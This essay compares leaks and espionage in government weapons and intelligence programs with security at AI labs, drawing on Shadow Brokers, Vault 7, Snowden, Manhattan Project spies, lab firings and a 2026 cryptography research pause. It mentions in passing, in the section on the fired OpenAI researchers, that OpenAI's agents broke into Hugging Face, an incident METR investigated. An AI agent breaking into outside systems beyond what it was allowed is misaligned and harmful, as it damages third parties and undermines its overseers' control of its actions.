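Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016) reports that investigators at first favoured the theory that someone working for the NSA had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer during an operation, and that Russian hackers had found them there. The person admitted the mistake soon afterwards. The NSA then watched for anyone else using the tools against American or allied targets. It detected nobody and did not warn the companies whose products had the flaws they exploited, which let it go on using the tools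 itself. If the theory is right, the NSA learned of the exposure almost immediately but took the lack of detected attacks as a sign that nobody else had the tools.

The theory may be wrong. In November 2017, after a 15-month investigation, officials still didn't know whether the cause was a hack, an insider or both, according to a New York Times report that Sophos' *Shadow Brokers cause ongoing headache for NSA* (2017) summarises. One of the many insiders they could consider was Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken classified material home over two decades, according to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. He had accumulated about 50 terabytes of files. But DW notes that prosecutors never linked him to the Shadow Brokers.

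The group first tried to auction the tools but didn't get the price it wanted, according to mnemonic's *Threat Advisory* (2017). In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix the month before, but many people hadn't installed it. On 12 May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files, and demanded money to unlock them. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June a more destructive program, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue to spread.

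Some people improved the leaked files. De Tomas Colatin, in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, mentions that someone modified a leaked tool to work on newer versions of Cisco's software. Similarly, users of the leaked miqu model converted it into a form that was easier to train.

The patches limited the harm but also made the tools nearly useless to the NSA. By contrast, a lab whose weights were stolen could keep selling the model, but no patch could stop the thief's copy from working.

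### Vault 7

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began releasing Vault 7, its name for a collection of material about the CIA's hacking tools. The release included nearly 9,000 documents and files, according to TechTarget. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer who had helped build the tools, had copied the archives in April 2016. He had temporarily been an administrator of one of the developers' servers. According to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*, managers had moved him to another branch after a dispute with a colleague, and prosecutors thought he wanted revenge.

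The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, almost a year after it happened. It set up a task force, which presented its findings in the *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017). The report is unusually frank, probably because the task force wrote it for the CIA's own managers. A redacted excerpt became public in 2020, after it was used as evidence in a court case, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office.

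The task force couldn't determine how much Schulte had taken, because the network kept no adequate record of what its users did. It estimated at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. The CIA monitored its main office network, but the developers worked on a specialised one, and the managers of such networks could largely decide how to police them. They valued speed, and the task force found that day-to-day security had become "woefully lax". Most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments.

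Even so, the network had passed its security certification and met every requirement in force at the time. It also held some of the CIA's most secret files.

The task force admitted that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state instead of a publisher, the CIA might still not have known about the theft. It thought the theft of the vast majority of data on the CIA's specialised systems might also go unnoticed. RAND's experts had a similar worry about model weights, but the CIA was describing an actual theft from its own network.

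The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have the Gold folder, where developers kept the final version of every tool. Gold was better protected than the other files, and at several terabytes it was harder to take out. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools even though Gold contained newer ones that were easier to use. This evidence isn't conclusive, because WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of what it had.

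The Justice Department said the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff at risk. In 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for the leak and for collecting child sexual abuse images. Some of the damage occurred because the unit that built the tools had not planned how to limit the harm if they became public.

### Peter Williams

Peter Williams sold hacking tools that may never have been classified. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, according to Uren (2025), and later became general manager of Trenchant, a maker of such tools owned by the American defence contractor L3Harris.

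Over three years, Williams stole eight components of Trenchant's tools, which the company meant to sell only to the United States and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The court didn't name the broker, but CyberScoop reports that details read out at a hearing pointed to Operation Zero.

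The eight components Williams stole would take up far less space than Schulte's archives, but they were valuable. Prosecutors said that he sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and he admitted that the theft had cost his employer $35 million. His contracts also provided for regular payments for technical support, so the broker was buying some of his expertise along with the files, as China did with Noshir Gowadia.

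Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, the same kind of charge Linwei Ding faced over Google's files. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. His lawyers maintained that the tools were not classified, and it is still unclear which ones he sold, according to ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026). The chief federal prosecutor in Washington said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices, but the Justice Department's announcement doesn't identify any attack that used them.

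### Snowden and Teixeira

Edward Snowden helped run the NSA's computer systems as an employee of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of files on the agency's surveillance programmes. American officials have estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents, though the journalists seem to have received far fewer. The NSA didn't know how much he had taken when newspapers began publishing in June. Two years later Congress ended the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

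Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks at an air base. He shared classified intelligence with friends in a Discord chat group, first by typing it out and later by posting photographs of documents. This went on for about a year before copies reached other websites in April 2023 and the authorities noticed. Some of the documents described weaknesses in Ukraine's air defences. His superiors had already caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job, but they warned him and let him keep his access. He is now serving a 15-year sentence.

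| Case | Volume | Insider's access | Time to detection | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Brokers | Unknown, many tools | Unknown | Up to three years | WannaCry and NotPetya |
| Vault 7 | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | Developer, briefly a server administrator | Almost a year | The CIA lost the use of many tools |
| Williams | Eight components | General manager | Up to three years | A Russian broker could resell the tools |
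| Snowden | Perhaps 1.5 million documents | Contractor running computer systems | Months | A public debate and a new surveillance law |
| Teixeira | Hundreds of documents | Network technician | About a year | Exposed intelligence on Ukraine |

Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all helped run the computers that held the secrets. People in such jobs need broad access to keep a system working, even if they never need to read what is on it. AI labs also depend on engineers who maintain the machines that store the model weights.

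### What did the protecting?

Classification by itself did little to protect these files. Schulte, Snowden and Teixeira had security clearances for their jobs, so the markings made clear that they were not allowed to share the files but could not stop them. Classification does determine who must be vetted before getting access, and it exposes leakers to heavier charges.

Physical isolation seems to have given more protection, at least against outsiders. Nobody has publicly shown that foreign hackers broke into an isolated American network in any of these cases. If the investigators' early theory was right, the NSA lost its tools on a computer outside its own network. Hacking tools carry this risk because an agency has to send them onto other people's machines to use them. A lab has an advantage because customers can use its model while the weights stay on its servers. But those servers have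 to be connected to the internet, directly or indirectly, unlike an isolated government network.

Isolating a network protects much less against someone who already works inside. Schulte's network was separate from the CIA's main one, and that may have made things worse, because the CIA's monitoring didn't cover it.

The Gold folder is the best evidence about what can slow an insider down. It was on the same network as the files that Schulte took, under the same classification system, and a thief had good reason to want it, but it had stronger protection and was very large. One folder is a small sample, and nobody outside the CIA can tell whether the protection or the size mattered more. Size can't prevent theft without monitoring, since the CIA may have lost 34 terabytes without noticing, and Martin took home more than that. A frontier model's weights also fill terabytes, so a lab that relies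 on their size needs to monitor what leaves the building.

The task force's own remedy was stricter compartmentation, both of the tools and of the people who worked on them.

Classification and isolation do little to protect policy debates. People in a meeting can remember what was said, and the seven who spoke to CNN didn't need to copy a file. A small group with a shared reason to stay quiet can keep such a secret for a while, but an intelligence assessment is of little use unless many people read it.

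Agencies can also take years to add safeguards they know they need. The CIA task force conceded that the agency had been too slow to add such safeguards after earlier leaks at other agencies. In 2019, six years after Snowden's disclosures, the NSA's inspector general found that the agency had still not put three security procedures in place, according to Nextgov's *Ex-NSA Contractor to Serve 9 Years for Hoarding Classified Information* (2019).

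## What keeps insiders quiet in each regime?

Schulte, Snowden and Teixeira had clearances, but so did about five million other Americans in 2013, and as far as anyone knows very few of them leaked anything important. Weapons programs try to keep insiders quiet by vetting them, limiting what each person knows, threatening punishment and appealing to loyalty. AI labs use the same methods, but their vetting, limits on access and penalties are weaker. Loyalty probably matters most in both, but it can also make people talk if they come to think silence harms the cause they joined for.

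### Vetting

Before the US government gives someone a security clearance, investigators review the applicant's criminal record and finances and may interview friends and relatives. Some applicants also take a polygraph test, which supposedly detects lies. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a standard check can take months or years.

Much of the evidence on whom these checks miss comes from PERSEREC, a Defense Department centre that studies which people to trust with secrets. In *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), PERSEREC's Katherine Herbig compared 173 Americans who had spied or tried to since 1947. Money was the usual motive in the 1980s. Among those who began after 1990, divided loyalty (an attachment to another country or cause) was more common, 80 per cent received no payment, and two-thirds volunteered. Financial checks are less useful against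 such people, because someone who spies for a cause may have no debts. Stricter clearance checks might not have stopped the 37 per cent of the later group who had no security clearance.

A check also describes a person only at the time it is done. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was short of money. He passed two polygraph tests while he was spying, and the FBI didn't arrest him until 1994. Similarly, Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019, three years before a Chinese company offered him a job, so even a perfect check at hiring would probably have found nothing.

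After Snowden, the NSA put more effort into watching people it had already cleared. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". The agency began to require two people to approve risky tasks, monitored staff for unusual behaviour and ran independent audits. A lab can adopt all these measures without the power to grant clearances, and Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to its weights.

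Labs would find background checks harder to copy because so many of their researchers grew up abroad. The think tank MacroPolo, which judges origin by first degree, found that 38 per cent of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions came from China, about the same as the share from the United States. AI Frontiers reports a share of nearly half, but that MacroPolo figure covers researchers worldwide, including those who work in China. An American investigator can't easily interview an applicant's old neighbours in Chengdu, and the Chinese government can put pressure on relatives who still live there. American law also generally forbids employers to reject people for their national origin, though it makes an exception for jobs that require a clearance.

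Labs including Google and OpenAI have tightened their screening anyway because of worries about Chinese espionage, the Financial Times reported in 2024. But suspicion can drive researchers away. In 2025 the physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind and wrote that Anthropic's statements about China were about 40 per cent of his reason for leaving. He took what he knew to a competitor, which is one of the losses vetting is supposed to prevent.

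Birthplace is a poor guide to who will spy. Naturalised citizens made up a larger share of the spies Herbig studied after 1990 than before, but about 65 per cent of the later group were born in the United States. A rule against foreigners would have kept Klaus Fuchs off the Manhattan Project, but also Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor while still an Italian citizen. It would not have stopped the spies Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who were both born in New York.

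Groves didn't always follow his own vetting system. In July 1943 he ordered his security officers to clear Oppenheimer, whose wife, brother and friends had communist ties, because he considered Oppenheimer essential to the project. No good evidence has emerged that Oppenheimer spied, so Groves seems to have judged him correctly. But a system that makes exceptions for essential people is weakest where a spy could do the most harm, and a lab that has paid a lot to recruit someone would be tempted to make similar exceptions.

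### Compartmentation

In his memoir, Groves called compartmentation "the very heart of security". Many scientists hated it. The physicist Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos, resigned in the spring of 1943 after about six weeks, largely over the security rules. Richard Feynman, also a physicist at Los Alamos, supervised young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. In a talk some thirty years later, he recalled that they had solved three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, and they solved nine in the next three months. Feynman may have embellished the story, and the soldiers would have improved with practice anyway, but he also remembered them inventing better methods and working at night unsupervised once they understood the purpose.

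OpenAI has moved some way towards Groves's approach. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had introduced "information tenting", which limited how many employees could see its most sensitive algorithms and new products. During work on o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, staff had to check that a colleague was also in the "tent" before discussing the project in a shared office. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on isolated computers, controlled entry to certain rooms with fingerprint scans and blocked unapproved internet connections. It had reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a competing model that January.

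The o1 project gives a rough idea of what a tent can protect. In July 2024, two months before the release, Reuters published the project's code name, Strawberry, and its general aim, both from an internal document. A source told Reuters that how Strawberry worked was a closely held secret even within OpenAI. The story didn't explain the method, which apparently hadn't leaked, at least not to the press.

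OpenAI's lead still lasted only a few months. Four months after o1 first appeared, DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with a paper explaining how it was trained. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice president of research, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and both explanations may be partly right. Compartments could not have prevented either independent discovery or distillation, because customers could see that o1 reasoned and could collect its answers.

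### Penalties

A spy in a weapons program risks far more than a dishonest lab employee does. Several Americans, including Ames, received life sentences for spying, and in 1953 the government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had recruited Greenglass. It is hard to say how many people such sentences deter, because people who consider spying and decide against it leave no record.

Punishment was often less certain than it looked. Hall never faced trial, because the evidence against him came from Soviet cables that American codebreakers had read and didn't want to reveal. Officials who leak to reporters have seldom gone to prison. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, so a harsh law that the government rarely enforces may deter less than a milder one that it enforces reliably.

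Labs mostly punish leaks by firing people. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner said that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal at the company. In January 2025 Meta's head of security warned staff that the company would fire leakers, in a memo that was itself leaked. A month later, Meta fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information and said it expected to fire more.

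Losing a job at one lab isn't a severe punishment for someone other companies want to hire. Aschenbrenner published a widely read essay on AI within two months of his dismissal and then started an investment fund that soon managed more than a billion dollars. Few employees would do that well, but most experienced AI researchers could find other work more easily than a physicist who had lost a clearance.

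OpenAI had a stronger threat until May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed it. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose the agreement itself. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

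Altman apologised and said that he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from their promises.

The threat of losing their stake in OpenAI probably frightened some staff more than a lawsuit would have. A lawsuit is slow and uncertain, and it would have drawn attention to whatever the employee had said, whereas OpenAI could cancel a stake quietly. But the agreement covered criticism as well as trade secrets, and the secrecy clause suggests that OpenAI knew how bad this would look. A single person willing to give up the money could also make the terms public.

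In October 2026 OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that they allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

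Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, which encouraged staff to consult independent experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. The three also denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. In the public statement, OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

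Outsiders can't settle this, because the material is confidential. OpenAI may have enforced a rule that the researchers knew about, or it may have begun to punish something it used to allow. Either way, Korbak and colleagues rightly point out that if employees can't tell which conversations are forbidden, the cautious ones will stop talking to outside safety experts, while someone deliberately stealing code won't be affected. State classification has many faults, but officials can tell from the "Secret" stamp on a document that it is secret.

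### Commitment

The Manhattan Project's official secret history, in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, attributes secrecy largely to "patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men", and the reasoning that publicity would help the enemy and make the bomb less of a surprise. The project's historians didn't think fear of punishment had kept people quiet. Their account was partly self-congratulation, and they didn't know how much Fuchs and Hall had told the Soviets. But security officers usually let careless talkers off with a warning, which fits the historians' explanation.

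Even scientists who came to disagree with the project stayed committed to secrecy. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 when he learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and he didn't tell the public why until decades later. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. They sent it through official channels instead of to a newspaper, and the Army later classified it. The country was at war, so going to the press might have seemed like treason even to people who thought the policy was wrong.

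Patriotism didn't keep everyone quiet. Fuchs and Hall put their political beliefs first, and Ellsberg and Snowden thought they were serving the public by disclosing what they knew. Herbig's finding about divided loyalties reflects the same problem, since people strongly committed to something other than their country can be hard to bribe but easy to persuade.

In an AI lab, belief in the company's mission is the closest counterpart to patriotism. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's mission had been "central to our lives". Many people at the leading labs think that AI could cause a catastrophe and that their own employer is more likely than others to prevent one. If they are right, a leak that helps a careless competitor could harm everyone.

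Employees also have shares and friends to think about. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to resign. Many were no doubt loyal to Altman and to each other, but OpenAI was also about to let staff sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the board crisis had put that sale at risk. Even the people who signed would find it difficult to separate the two motives.

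Shares and a sense of mission tie people to a lab less firmly than the war tied physicists to Los Alamos. Employees can sell their shares, as Xuechen Li allegedly did just before he left xAI. A competitor may be a few streets away, employ old colleagues and have a similar mission, so joining it hardly feels like going over to an enemy. And someone who joined a lab to make AI safe may decide that the mission requires telling outsiders about a danger. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his OpenAI equity for roughly that reason. A lab that relies on conscience to keep its staff quiet therefore has to behave in ways they can defend.

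### Should labs borrow more from the state?

The case for state-grade protection begins with what state attackers can do. AI Frontiers describes intelligence organisations with more than 1,000 staff that can run an operation for years. While their hackers attack a lab's network, other teams can recruit its employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or work out details of a model from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. A company that has strengthened only its network is still exposed to these other attacks. It also has no counterintelligence service of its own, and the leading labs' security is reportedly well below what RAND recommends against such attackers.

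Supporters of stronger protection want sensitive work done in something like a SCIF, a sealed and guarded facility where governments handle their most secret material. Nobody may bring in a phone, camera or fitness tracker, and the computers have no connection to outside networks. A frontier lab would also have to check that nobody had planted a weakness in its chips and servers.

All this would slow research, which is the complaint Szilard and Feynman made about compartmentation. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, replies that the strictest rules needn't cover a whole lab, because most of its work doesn't require reading the best model's full weights. He is probably right about weights, but his answer helps much less with algorithmic insights, which far more people need to know.

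Strict rules might also drive away staff. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. In 1943, by contrast, a physicist who wanted to work on fission had few places to do it outside the government's project. Nevo again answers that isolation would affect only small groups. If the government imposed the same rules on every American lab, staff would also have fewer places to go, although foreign companies could still recruit them and some would leave the field.

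Even strong security cannot fully protect a company that has to connect its product to the internet. According to AI Frontiers, researchers have already recovered part of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A lab could avoid this by keeping its best model off the internet, but it would earn much less from that model.

The most serious objection to secrecy is that it can hide dangers from people who would otherwise notice them. Feynman also described how the physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge in 1944 and found workers storing uranium in ways that might have started a chain reaction. For security reasons, nobody had told them what they were making, so they didn't know that putting too much of it in one place was dangerous. Oppenheimer had to insist that the Army let Feynman explain the physics so that the plant could be made safe. Groves's rule gave people the information their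 jobs required only if someone correctly judged what that was.

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Its *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes a similar argument about the most advanced AI. The group defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task. It expects that the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for months, to avoid a public backlash and to keep competitors from speeding up. Only a few dozen people might then judge whether the system was safe, and they would have strong incentives to believe it was. They could also gain enormous power over everyone else.

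The essay's comparison with the Manhattan Project is apt because that project hid the bomb from Congress more successfully than from Stalin. The AI Futures Project expects China to learn about a secret American system anyway, and concludes that secrecy would mainly keep the American public uninformed. It also predicts that a company would tell the White House to gain its protection, after which officials might treat a whistleblower as a traitor. But a more suspicious White House might shut the project down instead.

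It says a company should keep its model weights from terrorists but tell the public what its best internal models can do and why it thinks they are safe. It suggests letting at least 10,000 outside researchers test those models through a monitored interface, and letting employees publicly criticise the company's safety arguments without asking permission.

Publishing test scores and safety arguments would give competitors little technical help, and many of the leaks that embarrassed labs were about these. Giving 10,000 outsiders access to a model is riskier. A few contractors used Mythos Preview for two weeks without permission, and a much larger group would give distillers and hostile states more accounts to steal or buy. A lab could start with a few hundred vetted researchers. That would give up some of the benefit, but outside experts could still use the model without anyone outside the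 lab having a copy.

### The cryptography pause

In late 2026 the American government began to treat one area of AI research almost as it treats weapons work. Cryptography protects bank payments, messages and software updates with mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice, and AI models had become very good at such problems.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration and the labs had discussed the matter privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and a government AI testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected. They hadn't broken the encryption in general use, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. This stayed secret for months, then became public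 within a week.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | OpenAI had told researchers to stop AI work that might break cryptography | Leaked internal message |
| 2 December | AI companies had privately reported weaknesses to the government | NSA announcement |
| 3 December | The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | News report |
| 5 December | Both labs had found weaknesses and restricted access to them | Joint statement by the labs |
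| 7 December | Google had also paused, and the NSA was considering security clearances | Anonymous sources |

Mark Chen, by then OpenAI's chief research officer, sent the message there, The Information reported in *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. He wrote that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and that any such work should be strictly "need-to-know", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*. Like the memo at Meta, this order to keep secrets was one of the first parts of the story to leak. An order to stop work has to reach everyone who might do it, and Chen's was short, alarming and easy to understand.

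The technical findings seem to have leaked much less. None of these reports explains the weaknesses or identifies the algorithms that have them. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they were withholding their methods and even the exact dates of the discoveries. They disclosed only that the weaknesses were mathematical and didn't affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Far fewer people presumably understood the findings than had read Chen's message, and those people had a strong reason to keep the findings secret, since a leak could endanger everyone's bank accounts, including their own.

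A few weeks of press silence don't rule out theft, though. The government's announcement could also help a rival a little, because a foreign mathematician now knows that weaknesses exist, that AI models found them and that more computing power might take the work further. The government accepted that risk because it couldn't persuade companies to replace their encryption without giving them a reason. Partial disclosure also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how serious the threat was while the price of bitcoin plunged, until officials and labs issued coordinated statements to calm people.

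It is still unclear how complete the pause was. In a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), sources said that all three companies had stopped, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei wasn't sure that all of them had. The joint statement announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. But Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work took place and "who sees what when".

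The NSA's proposals would bring much of the secrecy system used in weapons programs to the AI industry at once. According to Geo News, they would require clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work, let the agency see important findings first, and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government last tried anything so strict in the 1990s, when it tried and failed to control the use and export of encryption programs.

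Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects a second failure, because foreign companies could do the research that Americans couldn't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. In the long run he is surely right, and Ridenour said much the same about physics in 1946. But the government only needs the secret to last until people have replaced the weak encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, but many hospitals, banks and small companies will take longer.

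That is a better argument for restricting access to known weaknesses than for stopping the search for new ones. The labs look for weaknesses partly so that defenders can hear about them first. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison exaggerates the loss because the pause applied to only one field of Anthropic's research, but in that field two months could decide who finds the next weakness.

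The NSA's reviews of unreleased models have also added to the concern that secrecy hides risks from outsiders. VandeHei reports that the agency examines these models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He considers this sensible and calls it something like "a secret regulatory regime". It may well have prevented harm, but outsiders can't check whether officials chose the right models or gave the labs good reasons.

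Clearances would create a problem for the labs' foreign staff. The government could classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it, according to a source quoted by Geo News. Quist noticed the same oddity in the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons. The cryptographers would still remember what they had discovered, and a lab in another country could offer them a job.

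## Can the two leak records be compared fairly?

The two leak records can be compared fairly only with large corrections. Outsiders usually learn of a leak from an AI lab when a journalist reports it or it comes up in court. Historians of the Manhattan Project can read the security officers' files, along with records of spy cases that governments released over the following decades. The wartime record would therefore look worse than the labs' even if the labs were leaking more.

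### When the spies became known

A press leak is public from the start, whereas a spy may go unnoticed, and investigators who find one may keep it to themselves.

The Manhattan Project's official historians thought they had avoided this problem, writing that prompt action in each espionage case had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information", a line that Aftergood quotes. On the same page, they praise the ingenuity of undercover agents, one of whom worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. Officials accidentally left out that one page when they released the volume in 2014, then published it a few weeks later.

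The New York Times dates the security history to December 1945. By then Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall had each given the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet code clerk, had defected in Canada with evidence against the physicist Alan Nunn May, though the historians may not have heard about it. They could describe how investigators had dealt with suspected spies, but they had no way to count the spies whom investigators didn't suspect.

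| Spy | Where he had access | When American officials suspected him of spying | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Los Alamos | 1949 | February 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Los Alamos | About 1950 | 1995 |
| George Koval | Oak Ridge, and a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio | Mid-1950s | November 2007 |
| Oscar Seborer | Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | 1955 | 2019 |

The public learned of the first two Los Alamos spies, Fuchs and David Greenglass, in 1950. Hall became the third in 1995, when the United States released the Soviet cables it had decoded. Seborer became the fourth when Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, pieced his story together from FBI files. There may be a fifth. In the early 1990s, memoirs by Soviet intelligence officers also described an agent called "Perseus" at Los Alamos, but Klehr and Haynes concluded that the officers had invented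 him to protect Hall, who was still alive.

Seborer was an Army technician who helped monitor the ground shock from the first atomic test. He moved to the Soviet bloc in the early 1950s. In 1955 a lawyer for the American Communist Party wrote a note saying that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", showed it to a colleague who was an FBI informant, and then burned it. The FBI released the relevant files in 2011, but historians took years to notice the few dozen pages on Seborer's spying, which were scattered among tens of thousands of others.

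Koval, who was born in Iowa, was a trained Soviet military intelligence officer working under his own name. His job monitoring radiation let him go almost anywhere at Oak Ridge, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*. The FBI later compiled more than a thousand pages on him, but the public didn't learn his name until Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous medal. Haynes told the magazine that until then historians had known "next to nothing" about how extensively Soviet military intelligence had spied on the project.

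Counting convictions would miss both men, as well as Clarence Hiskey, a scientist on the project whom the FBI and Army intelligence identified as a spy during the war. Prosecutors never indicted Hiskey for espionage, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

OpenAI's secret lasted a much shorter time. By Morris's dates, the press reported the break-in at OpenAI's forum about fifteen months after the company told its staff. OpenAI had already discovered the breach when those fifteen months began, so the closest equivalent in Seborer's case is the 56 years between the informant's report and the release of the files. OpenAI's delay was probably shorter partly because it had told a whole company, while the FBI had told very few people. Neither figure helps to estimate how long a lab might take to notice a theft it had missed.

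### Four years against eighty

Frontier labs have been obvious targets for spies only since about November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so any known theft since then came to light within about four years. If a spy copied a lab's training methods in 2023 and the secret lasted as long as Koval's, the public would find out in the 2080s. The average delay among known lab cases is therefore bound to be short, even if many thefts will stay hidden for decades.

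Comparing the two records at the same age would be fairer. The US Army took charge of the bomb project in the summer of 1942. Four years later, the public knew of one important atomic spy, Nunn May, whom British police had arrested that March, and he had worked in Canada. A careful observer in 1946 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the American sites had kept their secrets from Stalin. The absence of any known theft of a closed lab's weights is about as weak as evidence that the labs have kept their weights secret.

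The weapons record improved with age largely because governments kept their files and eventually opened them. Nothing guarantees that AI labs will do the same. A company can delete its security logs, or go bankrupt and lose them, and it has no duty to open its records to historians after fifty years. Lawsuits have opened some files, but only on subjects somebody had a reason to sue about. On the other hand, people change jobs often in the AI industry and may talk more freely about an old employer than wartime workers did.

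### The wartime rate

The two records also cover different things. Starting in September 1943, wartime investigators looked into even careless remarks, on the principle that security required "following all leaks to their source", in words quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. A machinist who boasted about his work in a bar could become one of the 1,500 cases if someone reported it. The same boast by an AI engineer today wouldn't change the public count, whether or not the lab recorded it.

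To turn the wartime cases into a rate, we need to know how many people were working and for how long. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a peak of 125,310 employees in June 1944. If about 125,000 people worked for two years, that makes 250,000 person-years:

1,500 ÷ 250,000 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent per person-year

That is one recorded case a year for every 167 people. The true rate is probably a little higher, because this calculation uses the peak workforce, which was larger than the average.

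This is about twice the rate per person who ever worked on the project, because turnover was high. At Hanford, about a fifth of the construction workers left each month, and judging by Wellerstein's figures for the whole project, a typical worker stayed for about six months. Someone who pours concrete for six months has less time to leak than a physicist who stays for three years, so person-years are the better measure.

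At the wartime rate, a lab with 5,000 employees would record about 30 cases a year. No lab publishes such a number. The closest public figure comes from Meta, which in early 2025 fired about 20 of its roughly 74,000 employees for leaking, or one in 3,700. Meta's figure covers only people it caught and fired, whereas Groves's officers also counted people they had only reprimanded, so the lower rate doesn't show that Meta's staff were more discreet.

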